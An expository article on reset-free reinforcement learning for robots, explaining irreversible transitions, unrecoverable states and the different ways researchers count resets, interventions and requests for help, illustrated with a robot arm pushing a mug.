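# Counting resets and irreversible transitions in reset-free reinforcement learning

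## Why learning robots need resets, and what makes a state unrecoverable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and gradually favouring actions that score well. Most methods need thousands or millions of attempts, and between attempts something has to put the scene back as it was, which is called a reset. Resets take almost no effort in a simulator, but on a physical robot a person usually has to do them. Reset-free (or autonomous) reinforcement learning aims to train robots with few or no resets. Researchers measure how well the robot does the task in the end, how often a person had to step in, and how often the robot reached a state it could not leave. A robot can succeed in 95 per cent of its final tests after breaking twenty mugs in training, so the success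 rate alone is a poor measure of what went wrong along the way.

Suppose a robot arm on a table is learning to move a mug from the left side to a coaster on the right. The arm can slide the mug around, but it can also push it over the edge onto the floor, where the arm can't reach.

### The basic terms

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Its parts are a set of states s (here the angles of the arm's joints and the position of the mug), a set of actions a (motor commands), the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a distribution ρ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, is the agent's behaviour: the probability of each action in each state. Time runs in discrete steps, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later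 rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ comes from ρ.

Many algorithms also learn a Q-value, Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An episode is one attempt at the task. A reset returns the environment to a starting state between episodes.

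### What a reset costs

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that requiring s₀ to come from ρ assumes a way to return the system to a starting state at will, as often as the algorithm needs. They estimate that ordinary training includes a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which typically means a few seconds to a few minutes of unassisted operation between resets. According to *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets* (2025), existing benchmarks for simulated robot control still mostly use episodes, with a reset immediately after each.

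Outside simulation, a reset usually requires either a purpose-built mechanism or a person (Patil, Rajendran et al., 2024). The robot in *Simultaneously Learning Vision and Feature-based Control Policies for Real-world Ball-in-a-Cup* (2019) had to swing a ball on a string into a cup, in 25-second episodes of 500 steps. The string tended to tangle around the robot and the cup, so the researchers wrote a reset routine by hand. It moved the joints to random positions from a set chosen to twist the arm as much as possible, which let training run mostly unattended.

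At that pace, a million steps of training would take the mug arm 2,000 episodes and nearly 14 hours of motion. If a person needs 15 seconds to put the mug back each time, that adds more than eight hours of work, and the person cannot leave between resets. In *Leave no Trace*, a paper on learning to reset, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) identify the waiting as the bottleneck, because data collection stops until help arrives.

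A reset either gives the arm a fresh attempt or rescues it from a state it can't get out of. Once the mug stands on the coaster, there is nothing left to practise until somebody moves it back. The arm can learn to do that itself, but it still tends to need rescuing. In *AVID* (2019), a robot learned tasks with several stages from videos of people. It practised both doing and undoing each task, and a person stepped in only for problems such as the cup falling over. *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022) reports a real-world task in which the robot alternated between attempting the task and undoing it in runs of 20 steps, with an outside reset only every 400 steps. The method needed no manual resets in theory, but the researchers still had to do a few to get the robot out of certain states.

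### Ergodicity, and the mug on the floor

The fallen mug makes the robot's MDP non-ergodic. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) formally requires that for every pair of states s and s′, some policy starting from s eventually reaches s′ with probability 1. Informally, this means "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". A single pair of states is enough to violate this condition. If s is the mug on the floor and s′ is the mug on the table, the probability of getting from s to s′ is 0 under every policy the arm could follow.

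This also undermines many exploration algorithms, which favour states that the agent has rarely visited and whose guarantees of efficient learning assume ergodicity. The mug on the floor is a rarely visited state, so such an algorithm will tend to push the mug off the table, and a single push is enough to leave the robot in a state it cannot recover from.

Researchers differ on how often real tasks meet the condition. Moldovan and Abbeel hold that most physical systems do not, and give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) counts many robotic tasks among those in which the agent can reach the initial state from all other states. Much depends on the physical setup. Sharma and colleagues note that a fixed arm can always open or close a door again, but that it could also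 push an object out of its reach, with no way to retrieve it. A raised rim around the table would bring the mug task close to ergodic, so the arm would need fewer rescues without having learned anything about edges.

### Irreversible transitions and unrecoverable states

The word "irreversible" has two meanings in this literature. An irreversible transition is a single step after which the agent cannot return to the state it was just in. An unrecoverable state is one from which the agent cannot get back to the starting states, whatever it does. Papers often mix the two. Eysenbach and colleagues, for instance, write of unrecoverable, irreversible and non-reversible states without distinguishing them.

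In the simplest setting, with no randomness and one starting state, the looseness matters little. Suppose the arm has gone from the start to state s, and its next step leads to s′. If it can return from s′ to the start, it can repeat its route to s and so undo the step. Therefore, as long as the arm can return to the start from s, the step is irreversible exactly when s′ is unrecoverable.

When a task has several starting states, an irreversible transition does not always require a manual reset. Suppose a robot arm can push a mug but not lift it, and the mug sometimes starts on the bare table and sometimes on a low shelf. If the arm pushes the mug off the shelf onto the table, it can never put the mug back. But the table is a normal starting position, so training continues without help, and the event counts as an irreversible transition but not as a manual reset. Whether it counts as a loss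 depends on what a reset is supposed to achieve. Eysenbach and colleagues define the ideal reset policy as one whose final states match the whole starting distribution. By that standard it is a loss, because the arm will get no more practice from the shelf.

Reversible transitions between unrecoverable states are more common than irreversible transitions between recoverable ones, and they waste more robot time. After a mug falls to the floor, out of the arm's reach, the arm can still swing left and then right, and the second movement undoes the first. These transitions are reversible, but the states are unrecoverable because the arm can't retrieve the mug. If the arm runs like this for eight hours at 20 steps a second, it collects 576,000 steps of data that are useless for learning to move the mug, all because of one irreversible transition, the mug's fall.

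### The degree of reversibility

Chance complicates matters, because a push near the edge may or may not send the mug over. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, therefore define reversibility as a probability. The degree of reversibility of action a in state s is

φ(s, a) = sup_π P_π( the agent visits s again after time t | s_t = s, a_t = a ).

P_π is the probability when the agent follows policy π after taking the action, and sup_π is the highest value over all policies (strictly, the least upper bound). The action is reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0. These are the only possible values in a deterministic world, but the mug's world is random, so φ can fall between them. If a nudge sends the mug over the edge three times in ten, and the arm can always slide it back the other seven times, then φ = 0.7. The nudge is then neither reversible nor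 irreversible, although the outcome each time is clearly one or the other. A correct count of risky actions will therefore differ from a correct count of actual falls.

The K-step version, φ_K(s, a), is the highest probability of returning to s within K steps. K includes the action itself, so K = 2 leaves one more action to undo the first. When K is small, an action that takes many steps to undo can get the same value as one that can't be undone. For example, if the arm needs 30 steps to move around the mug and slide it back, the push that displaced the mug has φ_10 = 0 and φ_50 = 1.

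Grinsztajn and colleagues also define the same quantity for a fixed policy, φ_π(s, a), and φ is the highest of these values over all policies. This maximum is hard to measure on a real robot because an observer can only watch the robot's current policy. An untrained arm may fail a hundred times to bring back a mug that a trained arm would bring back easily, and these failures look just like those of an arm that has no way to bring it back.

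Unrecoverable states are defined the same way, except that the target is the set of starting states instead of the previous state s. A state is unrecoverable when the highest probability of reaching that set from it is 0.

### From avoiding irreversible actions to learning the reset

Work on what a robot can undo began well before these definitions. In *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007) suggested giving a robot one general rule, to avoid irreversible actions, instead of separate rules against things such as collisions and falls. On this view, falling down the stairs is bad because the robot does not know how to climb back up.

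The rule was tested on a Khepera, a cylindrical robot about 7 centimetres across with eight proximity sensors. The robot took an action, then the supposed reverse of that action, and compared its sensor readings before and after. If the readings differed too much, the program marked the action as irreversible, and it used these marks to predict collisions. With only forward and backward moves, about 80 per cent of predictions were correct within 200 to 300 steps. With turns included, learning took about 2,000 steps. The robot learned to avoid obstacles even though the rule contained no information about them, and it learned at a speed comparable to that of a simple reinforcement learner that received an explicit penalty for each collision.

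In the same experiments, whether an action counted as reversible depended on what the state contained. When the state held only the wheel counters, every action was reversible. Failures appeared when the researchers added the proximity sensors. In their worked example, an object is 8 units ahead, and the robot drives 10 units forward and 10 back. The wheel counters return to zero, but the object is now 10 units away. By the same logic, if the mug arm's state held only its joint angles, pushing the mug off the table would count as reversible. Kruusmaa and colleagues also saw the wheels jam on uneven ground, and the jammed robot scored perfectly on reversibility because it ended every action where it had begun. Their test allowed only one reverse action, which corresponds to K = 2. They recognised that this was strict, because a robot could drive around a displaced object and push it back.

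Moldovan and Abbeel define safety for whole policies rather than single actions. They argue that full ergodicity is too strict a requirement, because there is nearly always a small chance that an unlucky sequence breaks the system. They use a weaker condition, under which a policy is δ-safe if, when someone stops it at a random time, a return policy can bring the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. They prove that a list of safe and unsafe states cannot replace this condition, using a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and the same action. The number of visits also matters. If every pass along the edge of the table carries a 2 per cent chance of a fall, the mug survives one pass with probability 98 per cent and a hundred passes with probability 13 per cent.

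In another of their examples, two worlds are equally likely, and the way home is different in each. Setting out is unsafe because the agent does not know which way to take, even though a way home exists in both worlds. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works across the agent's uncertainty.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel compute a lower bound on safety instead. Their algorithm first finds the best return policy and then the best exploring policy whose bound stays above δ. It handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, and the tests included exploration of Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtained similar guarantees with less computation, but also for a finite set of states, which is a much smaller problem than an arm with continuous joint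 angles and a camera.

In *Learning Compound Multi-Step Controllers Under Unknown Dynamics* (2015), Han, Levine and Abbeel had the robot learn to reset the task itself instead. As Eysenbach and colleagues describe it, the method learns a sequence of forward and reset policies for a complex manipulation task, and the reset policy takes over when the forward policy fails. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training robots, includes a simple version of this idea. It trains two agents side by side, each with its own policy, Q-function and reward. One moves an object into the target bin and the other brings it back. For the mug, the forward policy would slide it to the coaster and the reset policy would slide it back to where it started. If the forward policy leaves the mug in the wrong corner of the table, the reset policy can still return it. But if the forward policy pushes the mug over the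 edge, the reset policy starts too late. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore use a prediction to switch to the reset policy before the failure happens.

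## Defining the count

Switching to the reset policy early should reduce the number of rescues. Testing this requires a count, and researchers count at least six different things. The same training run can contain zero, three or four events, depending on which they count.

### Kinds of count

A scheduled reset happens at a time the experimenter chose in advance, such as every 25,000 steps. The number of scheduled resets follows from the length of the run, so it describes the experiment and is the same for a careful arm and a clumsy one. Sharma and colleagues also model help that arrives irregularly. At each step the scene jumps to a starting state with probability ε, and otherwise follows its normal dynamics:

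p̃(· | s, a) = (1 − ε) p(· | s, a) + ε ρ(·).

The average gap between resets is then 1/ε steps. Ordinary training has an ε between 0.001 and 0.01. For a robot that works almost alone, the suggested rate is one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.000001 and 0.00001.

A requested reset is one the agent asks for. The number of requests depends on both the agent's accidents and its rule for asking, so an agent that never asks has a count of zero even if it has left a mug on the floor. Learning a good rule is hard. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, the researchers gave simulated robots an extra action that set the probability of resetting at the current step. On Humanoid, a task in which a simulated human body learns to run, every algorithm did considerably worse with this action than with automatic resets. The researchers think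 this is likely because Humanoid has a much larger set of states than their other tasks.

A forced reset happens when the environment detects a particular condition, such as a walking robot being about to fall. The count is only as accurate as the detector. A camera over the table will detect that the mug has gone, but it may miss a mug wedged behind the base of the arm.

Requested and forced resets should be counted separately. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) compared two rules for running a real robot arm, one of which was to call for help after two failures in a row. That rule used more human time, but most of the extra time was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach, which would have needed a person under either rule.

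The other three counts concern what happened to the scene, whether or not anyone came to help. An entry is the step at which the agent moves from a recoverable state to an unrecoverable one. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) labels each state 1 if it is recoverable and 0 if it is not. Any nonzero chance of getting back is enough for a 1, so a mug that the arm could retrieve once in a hundred tries counts as recoverable, although most people running the experiment would pick it up well before the arm succeeded.

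Irreversible transitions include entries, further damage after an entry and, with several starting states, losses that leave the agent able to continue. Steps spent stuck are the steps between an entry and the next reset. An agent can also fail to make progress without being stuck. In one simulated task from the *Empirical Study*, a body lying on the ground has to stand up. Without resets, one learner stayed in nearly the same low position for a long time, although a way out existed. A monitor that detects lack of progress would log those steps as stuck, but they don't meet the definition because a better policy could have made progress during them.

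| Count | What it measures | Suitable denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled resets | Help that the experimenter planned | Steps or hours |
| Requested resets | Accidents, together with the agent's rule for asking | Hours or successes |
| Forced resets | Failures that the detector can recognise | Attempts |
| Entries into unrecoverable states | How often the agent loses its way back to the start | Steps taken in recoverable states |
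| Irreversible transitions | Lasting changes of every kind | All steps |
| Steps spent stuck | Wasted training time | All steps |

### One log under every rule

Suppose the table now holds a plate as well as the mug, and both start in fixed places. The arm trains for 100,000 steps. A person restores the whole scene at steps 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000, whatever has happened, and the arm cannot request help.

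| Step | Event | Irreversible transition? | Entry? | Steps stuck until the next reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Mug falls | Yes | Yes | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | Plate falls | Yes | No | Already included above |
| 25,000 | Scheduled reset | | | |
| 30,000 | Mug falls | Yes | Yes | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | Scheduled reset | | | |
| 60,000 | Mug falls | Yes | Yes | 15,000 |
| 75,000 | Scheduled reset | | | |
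| **Total** | **3 resets** | **4** | **3** | **55,000** |

The run has three scheduled resets and no requested or forced ones. It also has three entries. The plate's fall isn't one of them, because the arm was already unable to return to the start. The fall is still an irreversible transition, since the arm can't return to the state with the mug on the floor and the plate on the table. It also left the person with two objects to pick up at step 25,000, which the reset count doesn't reflect. The count of three resets leaves out setting up the scene before step 1, and would be four if that were included.

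The run had three resets and three entries into unrecoverable states, but the match is a coincidence, since the resets would have happened without any falls. The reset schedule does limit the number of entries, however. Once the arm is in an unrecoverable state, it stays in one until it is reset, so it can make at most one entry between consecutive resets. The number of entries therefore can't exceed the number of resets plus one, which is four in this run.

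Fewer resets can therefore make an arm look safer. Suppose the person had come only once, at step 50,000, and the arm had behaved exactly the same whenever it had a mug to push. The mug could not have fallen at step 30,000, because it would still have been on the floor from the first fall. The run would have one reset, two entries and three irreversible transitions. All three numbers would be lower than before, although the arm would be no more careful. Only the number of steps spent stuck would get worse, rising from 55,000 to 85,000.

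### Per step, per hour or per success

Dividing by only the steps in which an entry was possible removes some of this distortion. Three entries in 100,000 steps is one per 33,333, but the arm could only make an entry during the 45,000 steps when the scene was recoverable. Its rate over those steps is one per 15,000, more than twice as high. With a single reset, the same calculation gives two entries in 15,000 recoverable steps, or one per 7,500. Two or three entries are too few for a precise rate, but this rate is not lowered by the time the arm spends with nothing to drop, which is most of the run.

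Steps are a good unit for comparing algorithms, but planning someone's day is easier in hours, and the conversion depends on how fast the controller runs. At 20 steps a second, the 100,000 steps take 83 minutes, and the person comes about twice an hour. At 5 steps a second, the same log covers five and a half hours, and the person comes roughly every two hours. Sharma and colleagues equate 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps with a visit every few hours to every few days, which fits a slow controller much better than a fast one.

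If an attempt takes 500 steps, including the time to slide the mug back, the log contains 200 attempts. The mug was missing from the table in 110 of them. If the arm succeeded in 45 of the other 90, its success rate was 50 per cent when success was possible and 22.5 per cent overall, and it needed one reset for every 15 successes. Resets per success is a natural measure for a robot that has a job to do, but it is undefined when there are no successes, as may happen early in training.

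Some recent work measures how long people help instead of how often. In *UniIntervene* (2026), a person could take over a real arm with a hand controller during training, and the intervention rate is the number of steps with human intervention divided by all the robot's steps. *UniIntervene++* (2026) also counts human-controlled steps. Ten takeovers of 20 steps each and a single takeover of 200 steps produce the same rate, although ten interruptions are much more annoying than one. *UniIntervene* reports 57 per cent less intervention than an earlier method, HiL-SERL. By this definition, that is a drop in the share of steps, and the number of takeovers may have fallen by more or less. The measure also misses help that doesn't involve controlling the arm. The rate for the mug log would be zero, because a person who picks a mug up off the floor never takes control of the arm.

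### Performance per intervention

A count of resets by itself can't distinguish an agent that learned the task with little help from one that learned nothing. The usual way to score learning is to add up how far the policy falls short of the best one over the course of training:

D = Σ_t [ J(π\*) − J(π_t) ],

where π\* is the best policy, π_t is the policy the algorithm has learned by step t, and J is the expected reward from a fresh start. A lower total is better. Xie and colleagues keep the gap but add it up over interventions instead of steps. They call the result intervention-efficiency:

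I = Σ_k [ J(π\*) − J(π_k) ],

where π_k is the policy after k interventions. The two totals can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose the gap is 1 until an arm has learned the task and 0 afterwards. A reckless method learns it in 10,000 steps and needs 40 interventions on the way. A cautious method takes 50,000 steps and needs 5. Per step the reckless method wins, with a total of 10,000 against 50,000. Per intervention the cautious one wins, with 5 against 40.

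This measure does not count the time between interventions. A robot arm could practise for a month after its fifth intervention without changing the total, so sample efficiency has to be reported alongside the total. The policy also keeps changing between interventions, and the experimenter has to decide when to take the snapshot π_k. Finally, the formula sums infinitely many terms, whereas an actual run stops after a finite number of interventions.

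In their experiments, Xie and colleagues plot task success against the number of interventions, which avoids the infinite sum. They tested MEDAL, a method with a learned reset policy but no rule for requesting help, on two simulated tasks, placing a mug and inserting a peg. MEDAL used only 10 interventions. PAINT, their own method, requests help when it predicts that the agent is stuck, and it used 80 interventions on the mug task and 124 on the peg task, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. MEDAL's raw count is much lower, but it made no meaningful progress, and its curve on the plot is a short line near the origin.

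The definition also relies on the assumption that the best policy only visits states from which the agent can return to the start. This assumption fails if the task is to crack an egg, because every success uses up an egg and therefore requires at least one reset, however much the agent learns. For such tasks, the informative count is the number of resets minus the number of successes.

### Putting a price on help

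When an agent's reward includes a penalty for each reset, the count also depends on the size of the penalty. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* gives an example, again from Humanoid, in which the simulator reset the body whenever it was about to fall. One group of policies learned in episodes, so a fall ended the episode and all further reward. Another group learned in a continuing task, where a fall brought a 10-point penalty and the task continued after the reset.

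The researchers ran all the policies in the continuing task for 10,000 steps. With SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used learning algorithm, the policies from episodic training averaged 1.4 resets and 6.16 points a step, while those from continuing training averaged 163.5 resets and 8.01 points a step. The penalty for a fall is only a little more than the reward the continuing policies earned in one step, so running fast and falling often is the better strategy. The researchers would presumably have chosen a different penalty if a person had to lift a real robot back onto its feet after every fall.

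They also compared penalties of 1 and 100. With SAC on Humanoid, the higher penalty cut the number of resets from 215 to 2.2, while the reward per step, excluding the penalty, hardly changed (7.64 against 7.61), so nearly all of those falls had been unnecessary. But on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, SAC's average rose from 76 to 198 resets, although the standard errors of 69 and 133 are so large that this may be noise. Two papers' reset counts aren't comparable unless both penalized resets equally.

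Sharma and colleagues describe a stricter setup in the appendix to their benchmark paper. They add to the state a number h, the remaining budget for interventions, and give the agent extra actions for requesting different kinds of help. Training starts with h = h_max. If the agent takes help action a in state s, the environment moves from (s, h) to (s′, h − c(s, a)), where c(s, a) is the amount deducted for that help. The environment can also force an intervention, for instance when it detects an irreversible state, and the deduction comes from the same budget. Training ends when h falls to zero or below.

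Suppose the budget is 10 units, picking up the mug uses 1, and repairing the gripper uses 5. After one repair and four pick-ups, 1 unit is left. A fifth pick-up uses that unit and ends the run, so the arm never gets any further practice from the last unit of the budget.

This scheme fixes the amount of help in advance instead of measuring it as a result, so researchers can compare what different methods learn before the budget runs out. It also allows different interventions, such as picking up a fallen mug and repairing a broken gripper, to be counted on one scale, provided that people can agree on how much each deducts from the budget. Because the remaining budget h is part of the state, an agent could in principle learn to take more care as h falls. Sharma and colleagues include the scheme mainly to show that their framework can cover irreversible tasks. Their benchmark experiments use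 scheduled resets.

### Regret and resets together

Theoretical work usually reports both the total number of resets and the total regret. Regret is how much less reward an agent collects while learning than it would have collected by following a good policy from the start. A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the length of training, which means its average per episode shrinks towards zero. An agent with sublinear regret and sublinear resets therefore eventually performs well and almost never needs a reset.

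In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) treats a reset as an ordinary action that always leads to one particular starting state and earns no reward. To count resets, Dai adds a second reward function that is −1 when the agent takes the reset action and 0 otherwise. The number of resets is then the agent's regret under this second reward, measured against a policy that never resets.

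Dai also defines recoverability by reward instead of by whether the agent can return to earlier states. An MDP is recoverable in this sense if the best long-run average reward is the same from every state. An irreversible change can therefore be harmless, like stirring cream into coffee. In the mug log, if the arm earns reward only for moving the mug, the plate's fall does no harm by this definition, however expensive the plate was. The definition therefore gives sensible results only if the reward function includes everything the owner cares about, whereas a count of irreversible transitions includes the plate regardless.

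The two regrets are compatible only if the best policy gains nothing from resets, which Dai has to assume. This assumption easily fails. Suppose the arm earns 1 point whenever the mug reaches the coaster, and sliding the mug takes 20 steps in each direction. Without resets, the arm can earn 1 point every 40 steps. If a reset takes one step, the arm can earn 1 point every 21 steps by resetting after each success, so the policy with the highest reward uses one reset per success. Dai suggests treating such cases as problems with two objectives and looking for policies where neither objective can be improved without worsening the other.

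For the simpler case, Dai adapted UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by making optimistic assumptions about whatever it hasn't yet learned. The adapted version, Reset-UCRL, is given the exact effect of the reset action, so it doesn't need to try resetting to learn what it does. In a small simulated MDP, it earned more reward and used fewer resets than the versions without this information. It also never reset while in the best part of the MDP, although it wasn't told which part was best. Dai calls these results preliminary.

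Nguyen and Cheng (2023), in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction*, prove bounds on both totals. Training consists of K episodes of H steps. Each episode starts where the last one ended, unless the agent entered a reset state, meaning a state in which a person would normally have to step in. In that case the episode earns no further reward, and the next one starts from wherever the reset leaves the agent. The agent doesn't know in advance which states are reset states. The two totals are

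Regret(K) = max_π Σ_k [ V^π(s₁ᵏ) − V^{π_k}(s₁ᵏ) ],

Resets(K) = Σ_k P( the agent enters a reset state in episode k ).

Here s₁ᵏ is the state in which episode k starts, π_k is the agent's policy in that episode, and V is the expected reward over the episode. The maximum covers only policies that never cause a reset. In this model, help arrives immediately after each entry, so the number of entries equals the number of forced resets and the agent spends no time stuck.

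Their proof turns the problem into a game between two players. Write C^π(s) for the probability that policy π causes a reset in an episode starting from s. The agent should maximise V subject to C = 0. Nguyen and Cheng replace this constraint with a price λ for each reset, which may differ from one starting state to another:

L_k(π, λ) = V^π(s₁ᵏ) − λ(s₁ᵏ) C^π(s₁ᵏ).

In every episode, one player sets the Lagrange multiplier to try to minimize L, and the other chooses a policy to try to maximize it. Each player's regret is how much better it could have done with a suitable fixed choice. Existing no-regret learning methods can keep such regrets sublinear.

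Let λ̂ be a penalty per reset that is high enough to make resets not worthwhile. Raising the penalty from λ̂ to λ̂ + 1 lowers L_k by exactly C, the expected number of resets in that episode. Many resets would therefore leave at least one player with a large regret, most obviously the player who sets the penalty, for not having chosen λ̂ + 1. Nguyen and Cheng show that Resets(K) is at most the sum of the two players' regrets, and they prove a similar bound for Regret(K). If both players learn well, Resets(K) and Regret(K) are both sublinear.

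Episodes start in different states, depending on what the agent did before, and constrained problems generally need different policies for different starting states. Nguyen and Cheng prove that a single policy is enough here because the limit on resets is exactly zero. In each state, they discard every action that raises the chance of a reset above the lowest achievable level, then maximise reward using the remaining actions.

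They apply the method to linear MDPs, in which rewards, reset costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of d known features. With high probability, both totals are then of order √(d³H⁴K), leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the Lagrange multipliers. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound on total resets grows about tenfold, so the bound on resets per episode falls by a factor of ten. An episode can contain at most one reset, so the bound is uninformative until it drops below K, which happens when K exceeds d³H⁴. With 10 features and 100 steps per episode, that is 100 billion episodes. Because this is a worst-case bound, an actual robot may well need far fewer resets, and the bound is unsuitable for predicting how many.

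### When resets have to keep coming

The bounds also require every episode to begin in a state from which a reset-free policy exists. Nguyen and Cheng show that assuming this only for the first episode is not enough, even though an agent that never made a mistake would then never need a reset.

Their counterexample can be restated using the table. In the first episode the mug stands upright, and some of the arm's actions are safe while others knock it off, but the arm has no information about which are which. Whenever the mug falls, the person puts it back on its side near the edge, and from there it rolls off whatever the arm does. A single mistake in the first episode therefore causes a reset in every later one. For any learning algorithm, there is a version of this problem in which the actions it is likely to try first knock the mug off. If the chance of a mistake is one half, the expected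 number of resets is about 500 over 1,000 episodes and about 1,000 over 2,000. The expected total grows linearly with the number of episodes, even though a policy with no resets existed at the start.

Most of the resets in this example are the person's fault. The assumption is usually easy to satisfy in a laboratory, because people tend to put objects back where the robot can use them. But the reset count can rise either because the agent isn't learning or because the reset procedure leaves the scene in a bad state, so the log should record where each reset put the objects.

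### Counting requests for advice

The regret in Nguyen and Cheng's work compares policies from the states in which the learner's own episodes start. Without resets, this comparison can miss an irreversible failure. Once the mug is on the floor for good, no policy can earn any reward, so the learner loses nothing relative to the best policy and its regret stops growing. Nguyen and Cheng avoid this problem because a reset always follows such a state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that never get a reset, so it defines regret by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state but follows a separate path. If the mentor keeps the mug on the table and the agent drops it at the first step, the agent's regret grows for the rest of the run.

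A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and an agent with no further information can't tell them apart. The agent could try both if it had resets, but without them it needs advice from a mentor before it acts. The count is the number of times it asks the mentor.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They also prove that the rate of asking and the regret can both approach zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, which has no catastrophes.

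The 2025 algorithm keeps a list of states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, together with the mentor's answers. In each new state, it works out what an ordinary learning algorithm would do. If the list contains a nearby state in which the mentor chose the same action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also asks occasionally at random to give the learning algorithm more examples. The algorithm assumes local generalization, meaning that advice from one state becomes less reliable only gradually as the agent moves away from it. This assumption is harder to satisfy near the edge of a table, where a push that is safe with the mug 3 centimetres from the edge may send it over at 2.9. The agent therefore needs a description of the scene in which those two positions are far apart.

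Over T steps, the regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Leaving out constants, an agent would need about 5,600 questions over 100,000 steps if one number described the state. The simulated mug task in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark uses 12 numbers, which raises the count to about 64,000, or nearly two questions for every three steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only to a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

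Answering a question also takes different work from doing a reset. A person can put the mug back an hour after it fell, losing only an hour of training, but advice is only useful before the push, so the mentor has to be available throughout. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act, for a safe reward of zero. An algorithm that always acts in the first round can then have infinite expected regret, because the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. If every situation is far from anything familiar, sublinear regret is impossible, since the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking.

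## Predicting recoverability from a learned reset policy

Algorithms that ask for advice need a mentor available before every unfamiliar action. Leave No Trace, by Eysenbach and colleagues, instead gets its warning of irreversible actions from the reset policy, which the robot has to learn anyway. If an arm has often returned a mug from the middle of the table but never from the floor, the reset policy's value estimates for the two places will differ. The method uses this difference to decide whether to allow the forward policy's next action.

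### How Leave No Trace works

The agent trains two policies that share the same states and actions but earn different rewards. The forward policy earns the task reward. The reset policy earns a reward that is high in states that are common at the start of an episode, such as the mug standing on the left of the table. Both policies learn off-policy, meaning that each can learn from actions the other one chose, so every second of robot time serves both. Training repeats this cycle:

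1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. The agent computes Q_reset(s, a), the return to expect if the robot takes action a now and the reset policy takes over from the next step.
3. If Q_reset(s, a) is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not carry out the action, and the reset policy takes control at once. This is an early abort.
4. Otherwise the robot carries out the action and the forward policy proposes another, up to a fixed number of steps.
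5. The reset policy runs, also for a fixed number of steps.
6. The agent looks at the last N reset attempts. If none of them reached an acceptable starting state, it requests a manual reset.

Step 2 needs a Q-value because it scores an action before the agent takes it. The value of the next state would be available only after the action, when the mug may already be on the floor.

Early in training, the reset policy can bring the mug back only from nearby, so the threshold keeps the forward policy close to the start. As the reset policy improves, more actions meet the threshold and the forward policy can explore more of the table. Eysenbach and colleagues present this as an alternative to hand-written safety rules, which grow quickly in number and have awkward exceptions. Their example is a rule that a robot should avoid hitting itself, which needs an exception for clapping.

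The method assumes that some policy can reset the scene from at least one of the reachable states with the highest reward. The mug on its coaster meets this condition, but a cracked egg doesn't.

### Reading the Q-value as a probability

Suppose the reset policy earns 1 when it reaches a starting state, at which point the attempt ends, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, its Q-value satisfies

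Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × [ 1 if s′ is a starting state, otherwise Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and a′ is the reset policy's action in s′. The probability of eventually getting back to the start obeys the same equation, because that probability is 1 on arrival and otherwise an average over whatever may happen next. An attempt pays either 1 or 0, so its expected reward is its chance of success.

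If the nudge sends the mug over the edge three times in ten, and the current reset policy retrieves it in 90 per cent of the other cases, then Q = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. With a perfect reset policy, Q would be 0.7. An exact Q-value is therefore a lower limit on what the best possible policy could achieve, but the network's estimate of Q can be too high or too low. Q depends on the robot's present skill as well as the danger of the action, so it may be low only because the arm hasn't yet learned to retrieve the mug.

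Discounting weakens the link between the reset policy's value and the probability of a successful return, because it lowers the value of slow returns as well as risky ones. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.4 would block every return that takes more than 92 steps, even if it is certain to succeed.

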